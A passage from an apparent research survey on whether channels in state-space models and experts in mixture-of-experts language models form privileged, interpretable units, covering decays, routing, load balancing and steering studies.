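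The operations that fix the axes are not always the ones that matter most for a task. In selective copying, a model must retain certain tokens and ignore others that appear at random positions. In Gu and Dao's tests, a gated Mamba block with fixed filters scored 56.4%. A model whose filters depended on the input scored 97.0% without an output gate and 99.8% with one. The output gate can suppress a channel's value before it reaches the next layer, but it doesn't change the state stored in that channel.

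### Shared decays in Mamba-2 and Mamba-3

Dao and Gu describe each Mamba-1 channel as a head with one coordinate. Mamba-2 groups 64 or 128 channels into a head, and the channels in a head share a step size and a decay. With heads of 64, a layer with 1,536 channels has only 24 different decays. Any invertible mixing of the channels within a head before the recurrence can therefore be undone after it, as with the values in an attention head.

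Sharing a decay across channels makes the channel basis less privileged, but it is still privileged because the short convolution and SiLU act on each channel before the recurrence and the output gate acts on each channel afterwards. If single channels were just as interpretable in Mamba-2 as in Mamba-1, separate decays would be unlikely to explain why they are interpretable.

Mamba-3 has no short convolution. Instead, its recurrence writes a weighted combination of the current and previous tokens to its state, which Lahoti and colleagues describe as an implicit convolution. All channels in a head share the same weights, so unlike the short convolution, this operation does not distinguish those channels.

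### Hyena's long filters

Hyena, which Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Hyena Hierarchy*, has no recurrent state. Each channel has one or more filters as long as the whole text. After a linear map and a short convolution in each channel, the layer alternates between applying a long filter and multiplying the result, entry by entry, by a gate computed from the input:

zₜ ← gₜ ⊙ (f ∗ z)ₜ

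Here f ∗ z means that each channel of z passes through its own filter. Storing every weight of such long filters would need too many parameters, so a small neural network computes the weights from the token's distance. Hyena then multiplies them by a window that shrinks as exp(−αk) with distance k. Poli and colleagues vary α across channels to give the filters different lengths. With α = 0.01, the window still has 61% of its height 50 tokens back, but with α = 0.1 it has less than 1%.

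Different filters or independently varying gates would each be enough to fix Hyena's axes, even if all channels shared the other. The gates change with the text but the filters do not, so each channel always has the same memory profile.

Filtering each channel separately can work well for language. At 355 million parameters, Hyena used about 20% less training compute than a GPT model and reached a perplexity of 9.2 on a standard text collection, compared with 9.1 for the GPT model. But this design does not determine how well a model recalls information. Hyena, RWKV and H3 all filter channels separately, yet they scored 97.2%, 2.3% and 0.6% respectively in a recall test on sequences of 131,000 tokens.

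### From RWKV-4 to matrix states

RWKV is a family of recurrent language models. *RWKV* (Peng, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023) describes version 4, in which each channel outputs a weighted average of its current and past values. Each value's weight depends on a key entry computed from its token, and the weight shrinks with age at a rate the channel learns. The current token's weight also gets a learned bonus.

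Suppose all key entries are 0, the bonus gives the current token a weight of 2, and a channel has received the values 7, 0 and 0. If the channel halves its weights at each step, the three weights are 0.5, 1 and 2, and the weighted average is 1. In a channel without decay, the weights are 1, 1 and 2, and the weighted average is 1.75. This difference in decay between channels privileges the channel basis. The key entries also privilege it because they change each channel's weights separately, as does a sigmoid gate that multiplies each channel's output.

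RWKV also has a per-coordinate operation in an unusual place, before the linear maps. *HFRWKV* (2026) describes this step, called *token shift*, which blends each token's vector with the previous token's, using a separate weight for each coordinate. One coordinate might take 90% from the current token and 10% from the previous one, while another takes half from each. Their filters are then (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), which are not multiples of each other.

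In RWKV, only a normalisation layer separates token shift from the residual stream, so token shift fixes axes in the stream. In Mamba and Hyena, the convolutions come after a linear map, which can absorb a rotation of the stream. RWKV's residual stream would be a good place to test whether axes fixed by the function are more interpretable than those privileged only by the Adam optimiser, but nobody seems to have done this.

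Later versions of RWKV store a matrix in each head instead of a running average in each channel. At each step, the head multiplies every entry of a key vector by every entry of a value vector and adds the products to this matrix. Versions 5 and 6 assign a decay rate to each key coordinate, so each row of the matrix decays at its own rate and all value channels in a head share the same set of rates. This privileges the key coordinates, but the value channels within a head could be mixed linearly without changing the form of the recurrence. Version 7 adds the term described earlier, which mixes the key coordinates too. Token shift still acts on each residual coordinate separately.

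### Long-memory channels in Falcon Mamba

The most direct evidence about what channels do comes from *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave the 7-billion-parameter Falcon Mamba lists of facts such as "Mike likes Sara", then repeated the start of one fact and checked whether the model completed it correctly. The model did best on facts near the beginning or end of the list.

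Airlangga and colleagues looked for channels that could carry the first fact by multiplying each state coordinate's decay factors from the second token to the end of the list. The product is the fraction of an early value that survives. They selected channels in which more than 70% of the state coordinates (at least 12 of 16) kept at least 70% of the value. Over 32 tokens, a coordinate needs an average decay factor of about 0.989 to pass. The selected channels were sparse and concentrated in a few layers, especially layer 17.

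They then erased the selected channels' memory while the model read the first fact, in the three layers with the most such channels. Recall of that fact fell sharply, while erasing the same number of randomly chosen channels had little effect. A similar test worked in a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba model, although a strong effect required erasing channels in more layers. The drop was also smaller for longer lists, where the model already struggled to recall the first fact.

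This is good evidence that the model uses these channels to remember early information. But the random channels were a weak control. Most of them probably retained little of the first fact by the end of the list, so erasing it early would make little difference. The experiment also selected channels by their decays on a single input, without considering what they stored, so it does not show that any of them represents a name, a relation or another concept.

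Airlangga and colleagues did not test a rotated basis either. Suppose 5% of a layer's channels have long memories. A random direction has only about 5% of its squared weight on them, so erasing a few random directions would remove much less early information than erasing the long-memory channels. We would therefore expect the native axes to do better in such a test just because the decays act on them. Researchers could look for meanings beyond this by comparing long-memory channels with rotated directions among channels with similar decays.

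The step sizes also depend on patterns in the text. When Airlangga and colleagues repeated a token every few positions, the average step size fell as the repetition became more frequent, so the model's state decayed more slowly but also took in less of each new token. They averaged over all channels, so their result doesn't show whether particular channels detect repetition.

*HiPPO Zoo* (Goffinet, Hanks and Carlson, 2026) presents a simpler model whose memory coordinates are the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the recent input. One learned step size speeds up or slows down the whole memory. On a selective copying task, it rose sharply at the tokens the model had to copy and stayed low at the distractors. A single step size is much easier to inspect than a separate one for each of 1,536 channels.

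### An attention map for every channel

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, rewrote Mamba's recurrence as a form of attention. The influence of token j on a channel's output at token i is

αᵢⱼ = Σₘ cᵢ[m] (aⱼ₊₁[m] … aᵢ[m]) bⱼ[m]

where m runs over the state coordinates, a is the decay, b is the write weight including the step size, and c is the read weight. With one state coordinate, a write weight of 1 and a read weight of 2, a decay of 0.5 gives the current token a weight of 2, the previous token 1 and the one before it 0.5. These weights can be negative and do not have to add up to 1.

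Every channel therefore has its own attention map, which is the filter from the earlier analysis but with weights that depend on the text. The maps in a layer share write and read vectors and differ only in their decay rates and step sizes, so Ali and colleagues expect them to follow a common pattern. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) adds the short convolution and output gate to the maps.

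There are too many maps to inspect by hand. Ali and colleagues studied a small image model with 384 channels per layer, where a comparable transformer has three attention heads, and averaged the maps over all channels. Pitorro and Treviso instead calculated how much each token contributes to the layer's whole output vector, which accounts for what the channels carry as well as their attention weights. On a copying task where the correct source of each token was known, this method had an average precision of 0.86 in Mamba-2, compared with 0.49 for the averaged maps.

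Neither the average of the maps nor the total contribution of each token can show whether single channels are special, because both stay the same if we change the coordinates of the channels and compensate in the surrounding weights. To find out, one would have to compare the maps of single channels with maps computed along rotated directions.

### Circuits, steering and sparse autoencoders

Circuit studies have found that the short convolution can move information forward by one token. In Koren and colleagues' model of key-value recall, the convolution copies values in place and moves keys forward by one token. When the model reads the 6 in "A 6", it can therefore store the value 6 together with the key A. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* similarly found that the convolution in one layer of a trained language model shifts names forward by one position.

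A group of channels can share one of these roles. Suppose some channels use the filter (1, 0), which copies, and others use (0, 1), which delays by one token. Because the two filters are not multiples of each other, the convolution distinguishes the copying channels from the delaying ones. But channels within each group have identical filters, so the convolution does not restrict how they mix with each other.

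Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, 2026) tried to improve Mamba by scaling parts of its activations. In layer 20 of the 130-million-parameter model, they identified 668 of 768 "subspaces" whose activity varied strongly with the input. These subspaces appear to be single coordinates, since 768 is also the width of the residual stream. They multiplied 435 of them by 5 and 155 by 2. They report an average improvement of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks.

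The result provides little evidence about what any coordinate means, because the intervention changed 77% of the coordinates at once and was not compared with rotated directions. In a control on one instruction-following benchmark, steering the selected coordinates gave 72.5% accuracy, the same as the unsteered model, while steering random coordinates gave 67.0%. The selection was therefore better than chance, but the lack of any gain over the unsteered model is hard to reconcile with the 17.5% improvement that Mohan and colleagues report elsewhere for the same benchmark.

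They also link information about token position to coordinates 128, 256, 384, 512 and 640. Such regular spacing would be surprising if the model had learned it, because reordering the stream's coordinates, and the surrounding weights to match, does not change the function. The pattern may instead come from the software or the analysis. Retraining the model from another random seed, or shuffling its coordinates before the analysis, would help test this.

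*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* treats individual neurons as too polysemantic to compare directly, so it uses a sparse autoencoder that learned 12,288 units from Mamba's 768 residual coordinates. These units describe the residual stream after the channels have mixed, so they cannot show whether a single channel inside the block has a meaning.

### Outlier channels

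Mamba also has channels with unusually large values, which make it harder to store activations with few bits. Pierro and Abreu reported in *Mamba-PTQ* (2024) that these outlier channels follow the same pattern as those in transformers. *Quamba* (2024), a quantisation method, limits the largest values that enter the recurrence and applies a Hadamard rotation to the output before rounding it.

Because of Mamba's per-channel operations, a rotation before the recurrence needs different treatment from one after the output gate. Before the recurrence, a rotation would mix channels with different decays, and no later matrix could undo the effect. After the output gate, the next operation in Mamba-1 is a linear map, which can absorb the inverse rotation. The rotation itself must still be computed at run time, as it is after the gates of a transformer's MLP.

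## Expert routing in mixture-of-experts layers

A *mixture-of-experts* layer gates whole subnetworks instead of single coordinates. It replaces a transformer's MLP with several smaller MLPs, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token, so the model can have many more weights without much more computation. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, for example, has 32 experts in each layer and uses 4 per token.

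The claim that each expert in these layers has a single recognisable role is different from the claim that the units inside experts are easier to interpret than those of an ordinary, or *dense*, MLP. The two are easy to confuse, but either could be true without the other.

### One token through a router

The router is a matrix Wᵣ with one row per expert. Multiplying it by the incoming vector x gives each expert a score, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The layer keeps the k experts with the largest weights, runs them on x, and adds their outputs, each multiplied by its expert's weight. Many models first rescale the chosen weights so they again sum to 1.

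The table follows x = (1, 2) through a router with four experts and k = 2.

| Expert | Row of Wᵣ | Score | Softmax weight | Weight after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 3 | (2, −1) | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.03 | 0 |

If expert 1 outputs (4, 0) and expert 2 outputs (0, 4), the layer's output is about (2.9, 1.1).

The earlier 53-degree rotation turns x into (−1, 2). Rotating each row of Wᵣ the same way gives (−0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8), (2, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), and the scores are still 2, 1, 0 and −1. The experts' reading and writing matrices can absorb the rotation too, so routing does not privilege a basis in the residual stream.

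We can renumber the experts if we reorder the rows of Wᵣ to match, but mixing their scores would select different experts or change their weights. Even doubling every score changes the two weights from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.88 and 0.12. The routing function therefore fixes each expert as a discrete unit. It does not privilege any axes inside an expert, because the routing weight scales the expert's whole output equally. The activation function fixes the units inside each expert, as it does in a dense MLP.

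Trained routers can still depend on the native axes of the residual stream. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) found that router weights were largest on the coordinates with the largest values. In six models, the top 2% of coordinates by size predicted the highest-scoring expert with 38% to 78% accuracy, compared with 1% to 4% for random coordinates. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) predicted routing in gpt-oss-20b from the 128 largest entries of each residual vector. Native coordinates worked better than principal components in four of the five layers tested. Routing itself doesn't favour these axes, so the pattern probably comes from something else in training, such as the Adam optimiser.

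### Load balancing

Without intervention, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, so the others receive little training. Developers often prevent this with a *load-balancing loss*, N Σ fᵢPᵢ, where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i, and Pᵢ is that expert's average softmax weight.

The effect depends on which tokens go into the averages. Suppose there are two experts, k is 1, and the router confidently sends a sequence of code to the first expert and a sequence of prose to the second. Over both sequences, every fᵢ and Pᵢ is one half, so the loss is 2(¼ + ¼) = 1, the value for perfectly even use. The loss for each sequence separately is 2, because one expert receives every token, so calculating it per sequence penalises experts for specialising in a domain.

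Many training frameworks used something close to the second method, because they calculated the loss within a micro-batch, the few sequences that one group of processors handles at a time. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, compared this with averaging over the whole training batch. With micro-batches, the router used experts at similar rates in different domains, and no expert received more than 15% of the tokens in code or mathematics. When they averaged over the whole batch, many experts received over 20% of the tokens in mathematics.

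The change also lowered perplexity from 8.17 to 8.04 in a model with 3.4 billion parameters. To find out why, Qiu and colleagues calculated the loss on only as many tokens as a micro-batch contains, but drew them at random from the whole batch. Perplexity was again 8.04, so the benefit came from the variety of the tokens rather than their number.

According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), Qwen3 balances expert load over the whole batch, while DeepSeek-V3 adjusts a bias for each expert instead of relying on a loss. Results from older models may therefore underestimate how much newer experts specialise by domain.

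### From domain experts to superposed specialisation

Early studies of multilingual models found experts that mostly served particular languages, as *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) recounts. But in 2024 the developers of Mixtral, a model with eight experts per layer, reported no obvious link between experts and topics, and concluded that routing followed syntax more closely. Other researchers examined the tokens most often routed to each expert and found that specialisation varied widely. *The Illusion of Specialization* argues that models rely on a "standing committee" of experts in every domain.

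Lasy and colleagues propose *superposed specialisation*, in which each expert specialises in several unrelated narrow topics. Under the alternative, *domain specialisation*, one expert might handle anatomy, diseases and medical procedures because they all belong to medicine.

To test this, they used sparse autoencoder features from the residual stream. They calculated each expert's margin, which is its score minus the score it has to beat to be selected. In the example above, expert 2 has a margin of 1 and expert 3 has a margin of −1. They then estimated how much each feature raised the margin and, for each expert, chose the 20 features that did most to bring tokens to that expert in particular. A language model described every feature, and an algorithm grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

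If an expert specialized in one domain, all 20 features should fall into one cluster. Random assignment would spread them over about 16.6 clusters. The average was 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model with 64 experts per layer. Experts are more coherent than chance, but these averages are only about a third of the way from 16.6 clusters to one.

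One expert in gpt-oss-20b responded to words for injuries, code and mathematical notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components. Another responded to C preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices.

A count of exactly 1 is a strict requirement for domain specialisation, because with 50 clusters even a purely medical expert could occupy several. The count also gives a rare feature as much weight as a common one, so an expert with 90% of its activations on one topic could still have a high count. These problems make the number 11 hard to interpret on its own, but they don't explain examples such as preprocessor directives and spices.

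A second test used 10 million tokens from 16 kinds of text, including legal documents, scientific papers and code. Most experts in gpt-oss-20b received each kind of text at close to its overall rate. A few received code or scientific papers at a much higher rate.

### Describing what reaches an expert

RouterInterp is also a method for writing descriptions of experts. For each of an expert's top 45 features, a language model reads passages where the feature is active, including some where the token goes to the expert and some where it goes elsewhere. The model combines the patterns it finds into one description. A second model then uses the description to judge which of 100 new passages contain tokens that reach the expert. Fifteen of the passages do.

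The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of positive answers that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases found). RouterInterp scored 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.30 for lists of the tokens that most often reach each expert. On OLMoE the scores were 0.60 and 0.34. Showing the language model whole passages without dividing them by feature scored 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b, so dividing them helps.

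Answering "yes" every time would score 0.26. RouterInterp's descriptions are clearly informative, but their precision on gpt-oss-20b is about 0.47, so more than half of the passages they pick out are false positives. In a small check on 150 passages, the scoring model's answers matched people's answers about as often as people's answers matched each other.

### Why unrelated topics might share an expert

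Lasy and colleagues' first explanation is interference. An expert can use the same units to process two topics that rarely occur on the same token, such as spices and preprocessor directives. Similar topics are more likely to occur together, so keeping them apart should reduce errors.

An expert's features are more alike than random ones, occupying 11 clusters instead of 16.6. We might expect them to be less alike if interference were the main influence on routing. Interference could still matter, because two features can have similar meanings without occurring on the same token. Measuring how often an expert's features occur together would be a more direct test.

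The router's scores, however, are linear, so similar vectors tend to get similar scores and reach the same experts. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) point out that when k is 1, the vectors that reach an expert form a convex cone, so if x and y both reach it, x + y does too. Unrelated topics can share such a region, but the router cannot assign scattered patches of the space to experts independently.

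The second explanation is load balancing. If a micro-batch contains only a few domains, the balancing loss forces the router to spread each domain over many experts. Qiu and colleagues' experiment supports this, because changing only the balancing method gave experts clear preferences for particular domains.

However, an expert that prefers mathematics can still have many unrelated roles, both within mathematics and outside it. OLMoE's training batches contained about 4 million tokens, enough to cover many domains, so the explanation applies to OLMoE only if the loss was computed over much smaller groups of tokens. Nobody seems to have repeated the clustering test on two models that differ only in their load-balancing method. That would show whether load balancing causes superposed specialisation or only hides preferences for broad domains.

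### Paths through several layers

Even if single experts have several roles, a sequence of experts across layers may be more specific. Ye and colleagues grouped tokens whose highest-scoring experts matched at every layer from 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b. One group contained "overseas" and Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contained brand names, and a third contained words related to cholesterol, sugar and fat in three languages.

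Some of this precision is unsurprising. With 32 experts in each of nine layers, there are about 35 trillion possible paths, and tokens on the same path were routed to the same expert in every layer. Such a narrow group is much easier to describe than all the tokens that reach a single expert.

Ye and colleagues also separately clustered the part of the residual vector that affects the router's scores and the part orthogonal to every row of Wᵣ, which cannot affect them. At least 95% of the clusters were interpretable for each part. Ten tokens from a cluster included an average of 4.3 different tokens for the part that affects routing, but only 1.1 for the other part. Routing therefore seems to depend more on a token's function than on its exact form. These clusters lie in a subspace of the residual stream, so they do not make its individual coordinates meaningful.

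### Removing and steering experts

Several 2026 studies show that experts can have large effects on particular abilities. In one study described by Lasy and colleagues, removing half of the experts preserved most of a model's coding ability. In another, disabling a small set reliably switched refusals on or off. A third found experts that were most active on certain languages. Lasy and colleagues point out that none of this shows that an expert has only one role. For example, removing an expert that handles both Spanish and electronics would still damage the model's Spanish.

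Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, intervened on much smaller experts. Their model has eight layers of 1,024 experts, and each expert has a single inner unit. Its router maps tokens into a 64-dimensional space and selects the experts whose directions in that space are most similar to the token's. To steer the model, they moved a token towards a chosen expert's direction.

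Steering towards an expert linked to words such as "before" and "after" raised the probability of time-related words on 43 of 44 prompts, with a median increase of 321%. On prompts already about time, the total probability of these words rose from 0.17 to 0.49. The effect is large, but it can't be attributed to one expert alone, because steering changes the scores of every expert in the layer.

Blocking one geographic expert lowered the probability of geographic words by 23%, while rewriting its output lowered it by 46%. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this is a weak control because the model uses about 12 of the 1,024 experts in a layer, so a random expert is usually inactive. Blocking other experts that the router had selected would be a better comparison.

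### Units inside experts

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested whether units inside experts match concepts better than units in dense models. They studied 12 models and 58 concepts, including parts of speech, fractions in LaTeX and function calls in code. For each concept, they trained a classifier that could use only k inner units, with k between 1 and 64. High accuracy with k = 1 means a single unit is enough to detect the concept.

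Experts did better than dense MLPs, with the largest gap at k = 1. The best single units in experts often scored close to the maximum. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, also beat OLMo-7B, a dense model that uses about seven times as many. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing, rather than size, makes the units less polysemantic.

They matched models mainly by the number of parameters used per token, and the OLMo-7B comparison roughly matches total parameters. But neither comparison matches the number of units available. The table gives these numbers, calculated from the models' published dimensions.

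| Model | Inner units used per layer | Inner units in the whole model | Layers or experts searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, dense | 8,192 | 131,072 | 16 |
| OLMo-7B, dense | 11,008 | 352,256 | 32 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8,192 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-4B, dense | 9,728 | 350,208 | 36 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 4,718,592 | 6,144 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 28,672 | 3,670,016 | 256 |

OLMoE and OLMo-1B have the same active width, but OLMoE has eight times as many units in total. It also has three times as many as OLMo-7B, because each of its units has fewer weights. A model with more units is more likely to have one that matches any given concept well, even if its typical unit is no clearer.

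Searching for the best expert makes this problem worse. Herbst and colleagues reported the best layer for each dense model and the best expert for each mixture-of-experts model. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router sent to it. They started with 5,000 tokens per concept. An average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would receive about 310 of these, and only about 78 of those would be used for testing. With such a small sample, the best of 6,144 experts could score well partly by luck.

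Filtering can also change the proportion of examples that contain the concept. Each test began with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, but if 90% of the tokens that reach an expert contain the concept, a classifier that always answers "yes" gets an F1 score of 0.95. The router would then have done most of the classification. A fairer test would divide dense layers into random groups of units the size of experts, search the same number of groups, and keep the same balance of positive and negative examples.

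Sparser models also did better than Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts on each token. Total width is unlikely to explain this, because Mixtral has almost as many units as Qwen3-30B-A3B. But Mixtral has far fewer experts to search, and each is much wider, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sparsity.

### Superposition in toy experts

Chaudhari and colleagues controlled size more directly by training small autoencoders to compress 100 features into 20 hidden dimensions, either in one dense layer or divided among experts. The experts had less superposition than the dense layer, and dividing the same 20 dimensions among more experts reduced it further.

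The models in this comparison had the same total width but different active widths. With k = 1, the four five-dimensional experts use only five dimensions at a time, while the dense model uses all 20. The dense model also reconstructed the features more accurately, so some of the reduction in superposition may come from storing fewer features. In other experiments, the active width was equal, but the total width grew with the number of experts. Both widths can match only if every expert is active, so each comparison controls for just one of them.

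Another reason not to apply these results directly to language models is that Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean less superposition, not alignment with single units. Their experts have no activation function on the hidden layer, so each expert's hidden space can be rotated freely unless it has only one dimension. The study supports the idea that routing reduces overlap between features, but not that it puts each feature on its own unit.

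### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues also argue that whole experts are good units to interpret. For each expert, they ranked passages by the size of its output, asked a language model to describe the pattern, and tested the description on other passages. Most experts scored above 0.8 on this test. They describe the experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than in broad domains.

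Lasy and colleagues tested the same kind of description, which scored only 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. The two tests measure different things. Herbst and colleagues used an expert's 40 strongest passages and equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so always answering "yes" would score 0.67. Lasy and colleagues included ordinary tokens that reached the expert, and their positive examples were much rarer. An expert's largest contributions can share a clear pattern even if most of its contributions do not.

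Herbst and colleagues then wrote sentences that should activate particular experts in OLMoE. In most cases, the expected expert was among the eight that contributed most to the predicted word. But the model uses only eight experts per layer, so being in the top eight shows little more than that the router selected the expert. On sentences written for other experts, the expert was absent from the top eight 80% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a randomly chosen expert. Correct predictions of when an expert would be active are still useful evidence for the labels.

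The evidence for narrow tasks has a similar weakness. The researchers grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far each expert's preferred output words differed from its layer's average. In late layers, the difference was greatest with 5,000 clusters. But splitting a cluster can only raise this measure or leave it unchanged, so we would expect finer clusters to give higher scores even for experts in broad domains.

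### Does the number of experts decide the matter?

If a model has more topics than experts, some experts have to cover several topics, so adding experts should make routing more interpretable. Lasy and colleagues cite Monet, a 2025 design with a very large number of experts, as evidence that it does. Chaudhari and colleagues describe Monet's expert count as comparable to the size of a vocabulary.

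In theory, enough experts would remove superposition completely. Chaudhari and colleagues give a construction with one expert for every possible set of active features. If three of 20 features are active at a time, this takes 1,140 experts. With 1,000 features, it takes about 166 million, so real models have to share experts between combinations.

Making experts small does not ensure that each one serves a single concept either, because even one direction can serve several. Ternovtsii and Bilak call their one-unit experts "monosemantic by construction" because each reads one direction and writes one direction. But when they inspected the words that each of the 8,192 experts promoted, only about 15% of the experts had a single clear theme. About 65% were moderately polysemantic, and most of the rest handled common tokens and formatting or turned one kind of word into another.

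*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) describes MoE-X, which tries to make the units inside experts clearer by making them sparser, instead of relying on the number of experts. It uses ReLU, and its router favours experts in which few units would be active. Running every expert to count its active units would defeat the purpose of routing, so the router estimates the number from statistics of the experts' weights. Lasy and colleagues note that MoE-X needs more experts than is efficient for training or usual in leading open models.

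Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, provide the clearest evidence that the number of experts alone does not determine whether routing privileges a basis. They trained two kinds of language model with 768 experts per layer, 38 of which are active on each token. In the standard version, every expert can write to all 768 coordinates of the residual stream. In the new version, MoWE, each expert reads the whole stream but writes to only one coordinate. Rotating the stream would break this one-coordinate restriction, so MoWE's routing does privilege the stream's basis.

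The researchers scored each coordinate of the layer's output by testing a language model's description of it on new passages, much as Korznikov and colleagues scored units. They also corrected the score for descriptions that fit other coordinates equally well.

| Model | Evaluation loss | Readability of output coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 0.375 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 2.22 | 0.268 |
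| MoWE | 2.417 | 0.523 |

The standard model had as many experts as MoWE, but its output coordinates were less readable than those of the dense model. The gain in readability came from giving each expert its own coordinates to write to. The test does not measure whether the experts have clear roles, and it used only one trained model of each kind. MoWE also gives up much of the improvement in loss that standard routing provides.

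Mankash and colleagues used small groups of MoWE's coordinates to detect hazardous requests and change the model's predictions. They recorded the values of seven coordinates while the model read "A right angle is 90". Adding those values while it read "A rectangle has four" changed its prediction from "sides" to "degrees". In another test, 15 coordinates detected hazardous requests and a fixed pattern on seven coordinates steered the model towards refusal. The model's next word began a refusal for 99 of 100 hazardous requests and 9 of 100 harmless ones, while the equivalent method in the dense model worked on only two hazardous requests. These results show that small groups of coordinates are useful for control, but they don't show that each coordinate has one meaning, because the interventions changed several coordinates together.
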